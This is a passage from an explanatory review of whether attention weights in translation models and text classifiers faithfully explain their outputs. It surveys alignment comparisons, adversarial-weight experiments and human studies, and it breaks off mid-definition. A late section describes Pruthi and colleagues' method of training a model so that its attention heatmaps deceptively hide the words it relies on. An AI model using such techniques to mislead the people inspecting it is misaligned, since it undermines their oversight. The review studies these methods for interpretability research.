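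Chen and colleagues found better evidence that departures from alignment need not be errors. Late in training, the top layer of their Transformer, layer 6, became worse at aligning the upcoming word while the model's translations were still improving. They suggested that layer 5 was already attending to the corresponding source word, so layer 6 could collect other information, but they did not test this either.

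Some departures look like plain errors. In one heatmap from the 2014 paper, *said* has nearly equal links to French *dit* and to a period, an alignment Li calls spurious. The period could conceivably give the decoder information about sentence structure, but nobody would have predicted this link in advance.

Attention's departures from word alignments seem more likely to be errors for nouns, where they are associated with worse predictions, and more plausibly capture useful context for verbs. Ghader and Monz thought this difference could explain why other researchers had mixed results when they trained attention to follow word alignments.

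### Word alignment in 2025 and 2026

All the translation models in these comparisons are now obsolete, and the best current aligners do not use a translation model's attention weights. They pass both complete sentences through a multilingual encoder and compare the vectors. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes a simple method that links two tokens if each is the other's closest match. This works well in general but tends to miss links between very different languages, such as English and Chinese. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax to the similarities in both directions, keeps the pairs that pass a threshold both ways, and trains the encoder partly on human-annotated links. On German-English, OmniAlign has an AER of 0.110, compared with 0.206 for GIZA++ and 0.078 for BinaryAlign, which needs a separate model for each language pair. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment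 to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) extends alignment by vector similarity to whole documents.

Older alignment tools remain in use. *AlignFreeze* (2025) used fast-align, bilingual dictionaries and AwesomeAlign, a neural aligner from 2021. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) used AwesomeAlign instead of GIZA++ and fast-align to copy labels from one language to another, because its results were closest to manual work.

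### Why alignment cannot settle faithfulness

Agreement with human word alignments is not enough to make an explanation of a translation faithful. OmniAlign could align the output of any translation model, including one without attention, and its links would probably agree with human ones better than most attention weights do. But it would have no access to the translation model's computation and would play no part in producing the translation.

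Human alignment links depend only on the two sentences. They would be the same if a person or a phrase-based system had written the translation, so they cannot be used to distinguish between models that arrive at the same word in different ways. With forced decoding, the model may not even have preferred the word it was made to produce.

Attention weights could also match the human links perfectly even if the linked words had little influence on the output. For example, a decoder might predict *que* from *parce* alone, or the annotation of *the* might mostly carry information about *man*.

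Disagreement with the word alignment is no more conclusive than agreement, because a model may need words outside the alignment, such as *man* when choosing *l'*. In the made-up example, the link between *man* and *l'* counted as partly correct only because the annotators had marked it as possible. Without that label, AER would have worsened from 0.375 to 0.5, even though the model needed to attend to *man*.

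Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English model is a more extreme case. Its attention weights matched fast-align's word alignments for only 14.9% of words, but it translated well, so it must have been getting information from the source sentence. If that information came from the heavily weighted annotations, the heatmap correctly showed which annotations mattered, and only the word labels were misleading.

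Alignment is more informative when the source of a word is known independently. A number or an unusual name in a translation almost always comes from its counterpart in the source. One of Luong and colleagues' attention models correctly translated a sentence about *Miranda Kerr*, while a model without attention wrote *Lucas Miranda*. If the weight on *Kerr* were close to zero when the attention model wrote that name, the information must have reached the output another way, perhaps through a neighboring annotation or the decoder's state. A large weight on *Kerr* would be consistent with the name coming from that word's annotation, but confirming this would require changing the weight or the source word and checking whether the model still wrote *Kerr*.

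## Tests of attention in text classifiers

Changing a model's attention weights and checking whether its output changes tests attention more directly than comparing the weights with word alignments. Three pairs of researchers published tests of this kind in 2019, mostly on models that sort texts into categories. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiments did not justify such a general claim, and proposed four tests of their own. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently studied the narrower question of whether the annotations with the highest weights matter most to the model's answer. The recurrent models they all used are now obsolete, but much of the reasoning applies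 to newer ones.

A text classifier with attention is simpler than the 2014 translation model. It computes an annotation for each word and one set of attention weights for the whole text, rather than one set for each output word. The weighted sum of the annotations is the context vector c = α_1 h_1 + … + α_T h_T, which a final layer uses to compute the probability of each answer. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, the final layer had no other input, so information about the text could not bypass the weights as it can in a translation decoder. Attention weights should therefore explain the outputs of these classifiers if they explain those of any model.

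### Agreement with gradients and word removal

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, words with high weights should also count as important on other measures, and very different weights should lead to a different answer. They tested both predictions on ten datasets. Seven were for two-way classification, such as telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones (IMDB and the much shorter texts of SST) or determining from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient had diabetes. Two were for answering questions about a text, and one was for the inference task that Rocktäschel and colleagues had used. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM with additive scoring. For questions and inference, a vector for the question or the hypothesis replaced the decoder state in the scoring formula.

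They compared the weights with two saliency measures: gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that deletes one word at a time. To measure how far a deletion moved the output, they used the total variation distance (TVD), which for K possible answers is

TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ (|ŷ_1 − ŷ′_1| + … + |ŷ_K − ŷ′_K|)

If the probability of "favorable" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the probability of "unfavorable" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the TVD is 0.2.

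Each measure ranks the words of a text, and Kendall's tau compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose attention ranks four words A, B, C, D and the gradients rank them B, A, D, C. The two rankings agree on the order of four of the six pairs and disagree on A–B and C–D, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

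The table gives average correlations with the attention weights. For tasks with two classes, the averages cover only one (unfavorable reviews, baseball, no diabetes).

| Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, non-recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Short film texts (SST) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
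| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

With the recurrent encoder, the attention weights and the gradients rank about two-thirds of word pairs in the same order on IMDB, but barely more than the half expected by chance on the baseball texts.

The non-recurrent encoder transforms each word's vector separately, so an annotation contains information about its own word only. Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble came from the recurrent encoder, which mixes the words before attention weighs them. The contrast between the two encoders supports them. But some of the agreement with the non-recurrent encoder is simple arithmetic. As in the classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyzed, the gradient for word k has α_k as a factor. Deleting the word changes the context vector by

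c′ − c = [α_k / (1 − α_k)] × (c − h_k)

which also grows with α_k. Both saliency measures therefore have the attention weight built in. That is a good reason to trust attention more in such models, though it means that the high correlations are not independent confirmation.

Kendall's tau is also a crude measure for long texts. The average discharge summary in the diabetes dataset has 1,858 words, or about 1.7 million pairs of words, and in nearly all of those pairs neither word matters much. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could artificially lower the correlation. They replied that the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet that correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out, with inference as the only exception. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because softmax produces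 a long tail of tiny weights whose order means very little, and the other measures may not have the same kind of tail.

Jain and Wallace themselves said that gradients and leave-one-out are not the truth about a model either. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), describes work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of such measures and objected that testing one measure by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly ideal. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and focused their paper on what came next.

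### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a classifier's output. They kept each text's annotations fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights, and reran the final layer. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median TVD. For many texts the output changed very little, including some where a single word had originally received a large share of the weight.

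They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the answer almost the same. The difference between two sets of weights is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m), with m = (α + α′) / 2

KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p_j ln(p_j / q_j) over all positions. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches when no position has nonzero weight in both sets. For a two-word text, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a JSD of 0.37. The search maximized the JSD for each text while trying to keep the TVD at or below 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

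Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from a model's original weights but barely changed its output. The difference was often close to the maximum possible. In one unfavorable review, the original weights emphasized *waste*, from the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was favorable. Weights that emphasized *was* instead produced the same probability. Jain and Wallace wrote that the two words could not both be responsible for the output. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

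The conclusion about the heatmap is right, but the experiment does not show that *waste* had no effect on the model's prediction. The annotation of *was* may carry information from *waste*, so the model could still receive much the same information when the weight moves from *waste* to *was*.

The diabetes task was an exception when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that indicate diabetes very reliably, so that the prediction drops if those words lose their weight. For patients without diabetes there is no such word, and the weights were as easy to replace as in the other tasks.

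This exception also shows how little we can learn from Kendall's tau. The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.38 for the patients with diabetes and 0.47 for those without. By that measure, attention looks slightly worse for the patients with diabetes, even though changing it had the clearest effect in their cases.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter first set out their objections in a blog post. Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response, and the published reply addresses the revised version with two main arguments.

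One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the scoring network is trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the scoring network and chose new ones separately for each text. They did not show that any trained model would produce those weights, and they conceded that the scoring network might be unlikely to do so.

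The other argument is that a heatmap can be an explanation without being the only possible one. The classifier reduces an IMDB review, which averages 179 words, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. The equations allow this, as shown earlier, but the model still used one particular set.

Jain replied in a second blog post, which he and Wiegreffe later summarized in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that the scoring network is the right thing to study, and asked why researchers then keep showing heatmaps for a few examples. He also agreed that an output can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used.

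Even if alternative attention weights exist, the weights a classifier actually uses are a correct record of one step in its computation, but they do not show which words led to its answer.

### Four tests of a trained attention layer

Wiegreffe and Pinter used Jain and Wallace's two-way classification tasks and recurrent encoder, but left out the tweets because some were no longer available. They first checked whether the tasks need attention at all by training a second version of each model with its attention weights fixed so that every annotation counted equally. The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

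| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

The two news tasks barely benefit from attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. If a model does equally well with uniform weights, it is unsurprising that shuffling the weights leaves most answers unchanged. But the comparison with uniform weights tests the task more than any particular model, because a classifier trained with attention could come to depend on its weights even when a different classifier can do without them.

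They also measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models per task that differed only in their random starting point and comparing the weights for each text. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients look less remarkable. But this variation also makes the heatmaps less reliable as explanations, because a hospital that retrained its classifier could get similar predictions with quite different words highlighted, even if nobody had tampered with the model.

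In a further experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the recurrent model's learned weights to a simpler model, which processed each word without information from its neighbors and used the weights to combine the results. They compared these weights with uniform weights, weights the simpler model learned itself, and adversarial weights from the experiment described below.

| Weights in the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
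|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights performed better than both uniform weights and the weights that the simple model learned by itself, so they evidently carry information about which words matter for the task. Adversarial weights mostly performed badly, but on the anemia task they performed as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this exception to the unbalanced data, a handful of telling words, and adversarial weights that differed less from the originals than on the other tasks.

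The diabetes comparison is slightly biased against the adversarial weights, because the model that produced them was a worse classifier, with an F1 of 0.690. The IMDB comparison does not have this problem. The adversarial model had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original, and the adversarial weights were still poor guides for the simple model.

The link between good guidance and faithfulness is less clear. The test shows that the highlighted words are informative about the correct answer, but not whether the recurrent model used them to reach its own. A person who had never seen that model could underline *brilliant* and *waste* in the reviews, and those marks would probably help a word-by-word classifier too. An adversarial model would be expected to give poor guidance if it had moved the useful information into the annotations of other words, where a word-by-word classifier cannot find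 it.

### Training a whole adversary

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. The loss for each text was

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, and λ sets how strongly training favors different weights. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary cannot pick convenient weights for each text separately, as Jain and Wallace's search could. The table shows what happened on two of the tasks as λ increased.

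| Task | λ | JSD from original weights | TVD from original predictions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| IMDB | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.0005 | 0.494 | 0.029 | 0.759 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |

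On IMDB, a trained model could move its attention weights most of the way to the theoretical maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) with no real loss of accuracy. On SST, it could change them almost freely. On Diabetes, the weights were much harder to change without losing accuracy, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments, and at a JSD of 0.646 the adversarial model did slightly worse than a model with uniform weights.

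Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that most of these curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They disputed the degree, because at a similar difference in weights, Jain and Wallace's hand-picked weights had changed the predictions far less than a trained model's did. In one review, which praised "brilliant and moving performances", the hand-picked weights all fell on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread substantial weight over several words.

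These numbers look worse for attention than the title of the reply suggests. But even a trained adversary may not show that the original model's attention is unfaithful, because the adversary is a different model with a different encoder and may store its information in different places. Each model's attention weights could correctly describe that model's own computation. The adversaries do show that correct predictions put little constraint on the heatmap, so someone could probably train a classifier to appear to ignore certain words.

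### Removing annotations until the answer changes

Serrano and Smith worked with text classifiers and ran the removal test that the 2014 translation paper lacked. They set one or more attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer. They left the annotations unchanged, so attention could not fail the test just because the encoder mixes information between words. They called this test the lowest standard that attention might have to meet.

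Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions into ten topics (Yahoo Answers) or predicted the ratings of reviews (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp). Some models were hierarchical, applying attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Others had a single attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer in each model.

One test on hierarchical models with recurrent encoders compared removing the sentence with the highest attention weight to removing another sentence chosen at random. In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, only removing the top sentence changed the answer, while in about 1% to 3% only removing the random one did. The highest weight therefore does tend to mark the more important sentence. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the answer, even though these models usually weighed ten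 sentences or fewer.

The formula for deleting a word helps to explain this because it also describes removing a single annotation. The context vector moves by [α_k / (1 − α_k)] × (c − h_k). The factor in brackets is 0.67 for a weight of 0.4 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. The move also depends on how much the removed annotation differs from c, the weighted average of all the annotations. If every annotation contains roughly the same information, c − h_k is small and removing even a heavily weighted annotation has little effect. Serrano and Smith observed this pattern. Even when the top weight exceeded a randomly chosen one by 0.4, removing either annotation often had nearly the same effect, and the gap widened only when a single weight dominated.

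They then removed annotations one after another until the answer changed. A good ranking of importance should change the answer after few removals. They compared four orders: highest attention weight first, random, highest gradient first, and highest product of gradient and weight first. The gradient is the rate at which the probability of the model's answer rises as an annotation's weight increases, so it depends on what the annotation contains.

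The attention order usually changed the answer sooner than the random order, but often later than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient order changed the answer sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of attention and gradient often worked slightly better still. The comparison somewhat favors gradients, because they are computed for the answer the model gave, and the test is whether that answer changes. An annotation that strongly supports a rival answer may deserve its high weight, but removing it will not change the decision. Serrano and Smith mention this as a limitation.

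In some settings, the model kept its original answer for at least half the texts until almost all the annotations had been removed. This was especially common in models that used a recurrent encoder and attended over hundreds of words. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is not much use, even if it ranks them correctly.

A classifier might keep its answer after so many removals for two obvious reasons. The text may repeat itself, as when a hostile review complains in every paragraph, or the encoder may copy a few decisive words into many annotations. Serrano and Smith partly separated these causes by changing the encoder while using the same texts. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with close neighbors, answers changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, they changed after even fewer, and attention was about as good a guide as the gradients or better.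 The texts were equally repetitive throughout, so the recurrent encoder must be responsible for much of the effect.

This probably also explains many of Jain and Wallace's results. If the decisive information is in hundreds of annotations, almost any set of weights will pick up enough of it. Removing the encoder makes the heatmap easier to trust but lowers accuracy. In the models with one attention layer, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews.

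### Where the two sides agree

The titles of the two main papers make the dispute sound more absolute than it was. In 2023, the organizers of a research workshop asked people from different labs to reconcile often conflicting work, according to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*. Jain and Wiegreffe gave one of the resulting talks, which included a slide headed "We agreed on many things".

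They agreed that both papers were about faithful explanations of individual predictions, that both searches had found adversarial weights, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They also agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be faithful under certain conditions. They stressed that researchers have to persuade their audience that a given test is meaningful, because there is no known correct explanation to compare with. They presented two readings of the adversarial-training results. The first is that predictions change quickly as the weights diverge, which supports attention as an explanation. The second is that the changes in prediction are too small, and the differences between random seeds too large, to support using the weights as faithful explanations.

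This conclusion is fair, but it gives little help to someone interpreting a particular heatmap. The diabetes results suggest that attention is more informative when a few words determine the answer and the model needs those words to predict it. Even then, testing the model in question is better than relying on results from another task. Some researchers have since tried to make classifiers meet this condition by retraining them for faithfulness.

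Jain and Wiegreffe doubted that attention was still very useful for explaining individual outputs of newer models, and considered it important mainly for studying the general mechanisms inside Transformers. A version of Meta's LLaMA language model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers with 40 heads each, which produce about 160,000 sets of weights for a 100-word input. A common shortcut for classifiers based on BERT is to take only the last layer's attention from a special classification token and average it over the heads. This gives a single row of weights but ignores the earlier layers.

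### What people make of attention maps

None of these experiments involved readers, so they could not measure plausibility. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a later article for a general audience, Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a model that forecasts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry. An explanation that reported this would be faithful but implausible, and the developers would badly need to see it. Studies with human participants therefore cannot replace the tests above, but they can show whether attention maps convince or help people.

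In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) applied the shortcut just described to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They asked 100 employees of a data science consultancy to classify film texts in which some words had a blue background. The shading came from attention, from LIME, from SHAP (which divides a prediction among the words with a formula from game theory) or from random numbers.

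| Task | Time with attention | Time with random shading | Accuracy with attention | Accuracy with random shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable or unfavorable | 10.52 s | 11.21 s | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Film genre, first pair | 9.13 s | 8.79 s | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| Film genre, second pair | 10.85 s | 12.28 s | 85.9% | 83.0% |

Attention shading made people significantly faster than random shading in two of the three tasks, and it helped about as much as LIME and SHAP. Bhan and colleagues took this as validation of attention as an explanation. But the gains are small, and the study had no plain-text condition, so the difference may come from random shading distracting people. Participants also saw only texts that DistilBERT had classified correctly. Shading that points toward the model's answer helps when that answer is right, but it might be just as persuasive when the model is wrong.

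Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, did include plain text. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from XLNet, another Transformer. The attention weights came from its last layer and were averaged over heads. The model was very accurate, with an average F1 of 0.97, but the experts mostly rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words around 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4.

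The experts' ratings of how helpful the weights were also depended on how the interface displayed them, even with the same model. For systematic reviews, a shaded background scored 2.58 and bars under the words scored 1.75, although people can judge the length of a bar more precisely than the depth of a color. On a workload questionnaire, the experts reported the least mental effort with shaded backgrounds and the least frustration with plain text. These differences are only suggestive because there were five participants, and the experts were already used to the plain version.

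A third study, *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), has the broadest title but the weakest connection to attention weights. It tested how well 180 people, divided into nine groups, could predict when an image classifier, VGG-16, would identify birds correctly. Five groups saw heatmaps over the pictures and did no better than a group that saw no explanation. People who saw which concepts the classifier had relied on, or what change to a picture would have altered the answer, did better. They also rated those explanations more useful, at 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps.

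VGG-16 has no attention layer. The heatmaps came from LIME, gradients and related saliency methods, which Akula and Zhu grouped under the name "attention". Their results are evidence that heatmaps over pictures may not help people anticipate a model's mistakes, however the heatmaps are produced. The results are not specific to learned attention weights, and they cannot show whether heatmaps from attention weights or from saliency methods are faithful.

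Some older evidence suggests that attention can match human judgment. Jain and Wallace cite a 2016 comparison by Pappas and Popescu-Belis in which learned weights correlated with human attention to the same documents. The correlation was fairly strong where people agreed with one another. Attention maps seem moderately plausible for text at best, and much of their appeal may depend on the task and on how the maps are drawn.

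### How far the results apply to translation

Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested a translation model. Jain and Wallace thought that people more often want explanations from classifiers, and both papers left tasks that output sequences to future work. Their results therefore do not directly answer the question that the 2014 heatmaps raised. Some differences between classifiers and translation models suggest that attention explains translation models better than it explains classifiers, while others suggest the reverse.

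As the equations suggested, it is much harder to change the attention weights without changing the output in a translator than in a classifier. Each output word is one of tens of thousands of options, and a changed context vector also alters the decoder's state, which affects later words. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a hint of this in Jain and Wallace's results. The task with the most open-ended answers, questions about CNN articles, was also one where shuffling the weights had a considerable effect.

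A translation decoder can also use the previous word and its own state, so its attention weights may matter less than they do in these classifiers.

The removal test would also need changes for translation. Serrano and Smith relied on the fact that a classifier's prediction is usually stable, so a change in it is meaningful. In translation, a tiny disturbance can replace a word with a near-synonym, such as "small" with "little". If every such replacement counted, almost any annotation would look important, so researchers would first have to decide how large a change in the output is worth explaining.

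## Tests of attention in translation models

A translation model's large vocabulary should make its attention weights harder to tamper with than a classifier's, but the model can also rely on the words it has already produced. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, note that a source word's importance therefore depends on both the translation so far and the next word. After *ladies and*, for example, a decoder can predict *gentlemen* with little information from the source sentence.

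### Changing the weights one step at a time

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often a translation model would choose the same word with different attention weights. They used a recurrent German-to-English model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and one of Luong's scoring formulas, s · W_a h_j. After the model had translated a sentence normally, they replaced the weights for one output word at a time, kept the rest of the translation fixed, and checked whether that word was still the model's first choice.

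They reasoned that contradictory explanations should not fit the same decision. If the model still chose the same word when the largest weight was on a different source word, the original weights could not justify that choice. They changed the weights in three ways: shuffling them (as Jain and Wallace had done), making them all equal, and removing the largest. They also ran four controls, included in the table, to see how sensitive the decoder was.

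| Weights at the step | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Control: only the top annotation | 71% | 83% |
| Control: largest weight kept, the others made equal | 86% | 86% |
| Control: only the last annotation | 20% | 2% |
| Control: all weights zero | 9% | 0% |

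Function words here are grammatical words such as *the* and *is*, plus punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. They made up about two-thirds of the output, so just over half of all output words stayed the same under at least one contradictory set of attention weights.

In one example from Moradi and colleagues, a model translated a German sentence about opening up some material to all. When the model produced the word *accessible*, it originally gave most of the attention weight to *verfügbar* ("accessible"). The researchers then took all the weight away from *verfügbar* and gave the most to *alle* ("everyone"), and the model still produced *accessible*.

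The annotation of *alle* may contain much of the information the model needs about *verfügbar*, because *alle* comes right before *verfügbar* in the German sentence and the encoder's backward network processes *verfügbar* and then *alle*. The decoder's state could also have supplied the word, since it depends on the context vectors from earlier steps, which the researchers had not changed. The heatmaps show neither possibility, so the original looks like an obvious explanation and the altered one looks absurd. The example shows that the model could do without the annotation of *verfügbar* at this step, but not that it could do without the word itself.

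### Which words depend on attention

Moradi and colleagues' explanation for the gap between function and content words is that function words depend more on the English already produced, and content words more on the German. Their counts for individual words fit this explanation, and predictability seems to matter more than grammatical category. The ending *'t*, as in *don't*, stayed the same 96% of the time under at least one of the three replacements, but *this* only 42%. Among content words, the figure was 88% for *bit*, 87% for *course* and 73% for *states*, all of which often complete a stock phrase (*a little bit*, *of course*, *united states*), but only 29% for *just*.

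The end-of-sentence marker stayed the same 94% of the time. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some decoder units track the translation's length, and conclude that these units, not attention, trigger the marker. They therefore advise against using heatmaps to explain why a translation stopped too early. The advice is sound, but the marker seems to depend on some kind of context vector. It stayed the same 99% of the time when the decoder received only the last annotation, but never when all the weights were zero.

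The control with zero weights is hard to interpret. Only commas stayed the same, which Moradi and colleagues took as a sign that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention. But commas made up about 9% of all function words in the output, so a decoder that responded to every zero context vector with a comma would have produced the same results as in the table, 9% and 0%. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so the decoder had probably never received a zero context vector in training, and its response may reveal little about its normal behavior.

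The other controls are more informative. The model still produced 83% of content words when it had only the annotation with the largest weight, but 15% when that annotation was removed. For most content words, then, the top annotation was both enough to produce the word and hard to replace. Function words depended less on any particular annotation: 71% stayed the same with only the top annotation, and 52% stayed the same without it.

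### Do the results count against attention?

Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention weights cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. They also considered their percentages lower bounds, because they tried only three replacements and a wider search would raise them. This is probably right, since a search could, for instance, move the weight to whichever neighboring annotation contained the most information about the original word.

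But their criterion was also lenient, because they counted a word as unchanged whenever it remained the most probable one, even if its probability had fallen from 0.95 to 0.40. Jain and Wallace were much stricter in their adversarial search on classifiers, where they tried to keep the whole set of predicted probabilities almost the same.

The figures support the negative conclusion for function words, which often stayed the same when the decoder's attention weights were replaced. They are evidence against it for content words, 79% of which changed under all three replacements. Readers of a translation heatmap usually care about content words. A bright square for a noun is fairly good evidence that the annotation mattered, but not necessarily that the source word printed beside it did.

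### Changing the weights at every step

Changing the weights throughout a sentence has a much larger effect. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) applied the same changes to recurrent classifiers and English-to-German translation models, all with Bahdanau's additive scoring. The table gives accuracy for classifying film reviews (IMDB) and BLEU for translating image captions (Multi30k) and news commentary.

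| Attention weights | Film reviews | Image captions | News commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 90.7% | 31.3 | 12.6 |
| Uniform in training and testing | 89.9% | 20.9 | 3.9 |
| Uniform in testing only | 84.4% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Shuffled in testing only | 85.6% | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The classifier lost a few points, while the translators stopped working. This is consistent with a test by Moradi and colleagues, in which uniform weights changed about 60% of output words even though all the preceding words were correct. When the weights are uniform at every step, each changed word also becomes input for the next, so the errors accumulate.

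Neither this collapse nor the BLEU comparison in the 2014 paper shows that annotations with larger weights are more important. Vashishth and colleagues tested this by repeating Serrano and Smith's experiment, which compared the effect of removing the annotation with the largest weight to that of removing a random one. The difference was small in classifiers, even when the two weights were far apart, but in translation, removing the annotation with the largest weight changed the output substantially more.

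Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast between classifiers and translation models to what the weights depend on. In a classifier, the weights depend on a single text, and the researchers argue that these weights merely act as a gate that lets some of it through. In translation, the weights also depend on the decoder's state. This difference doesn't by itself make the weights explanatory. For example, in one of their models for the inference task, the hypothesis could reach the final layer only by influencing the weights on the premise, so making the weights uniform removed all information about the hypothesis. Accuracy fell from 75.7% to about 34%, roughly what guessing among three answers would achieve. The weights were indispensable because they carried information about the hypothesis, whether or not they picked out the important words of the premise.

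### Training a translator to look elsewhere

A translation model can also learn to keep its weights off the words that matter. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

For English-to-German translation, the forbidden words for each output word were the source words that fast-align linked to it.

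| Model | BLEU | Weight on linked words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Uniform weights | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| No attention | 14.9 | – |

With the milder penalty, the model gave the linked words little more weight than uniform attention would, yet it translated almost as well as before. But the ordinary model already gave these words an unusually small share of its attention, compared with the roughly 60% that Koehn and Knowles found in most translation directions. A one-position shift in attention could explain the small share, in which case the penalty had less attention to suppress.

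Artificial tasks avoid the problem because the input word responsible for each output is known exactly. On a sequence-reversal task, the strong penalty cut the attention weight on the correct word from 94.1% to 0.01% but lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.8%. A model without attention reached 84.1%. Depending on the random starting point of training, some heatmaps from the penalized models were off by one or two positions, and others put all the weight on the first annotation. The models could still perform well because the recurrent encoder carried information about each word to other positions. A developer could evidently produce a misleading heatmap on purpose with little loss of quality, but this does not mean that ordinary training produces misleading heatmaps.

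### Measuring and improving faithfulness

Two years after their first study, the same group turned its test into a score. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, defined the faithfulness of a model M as

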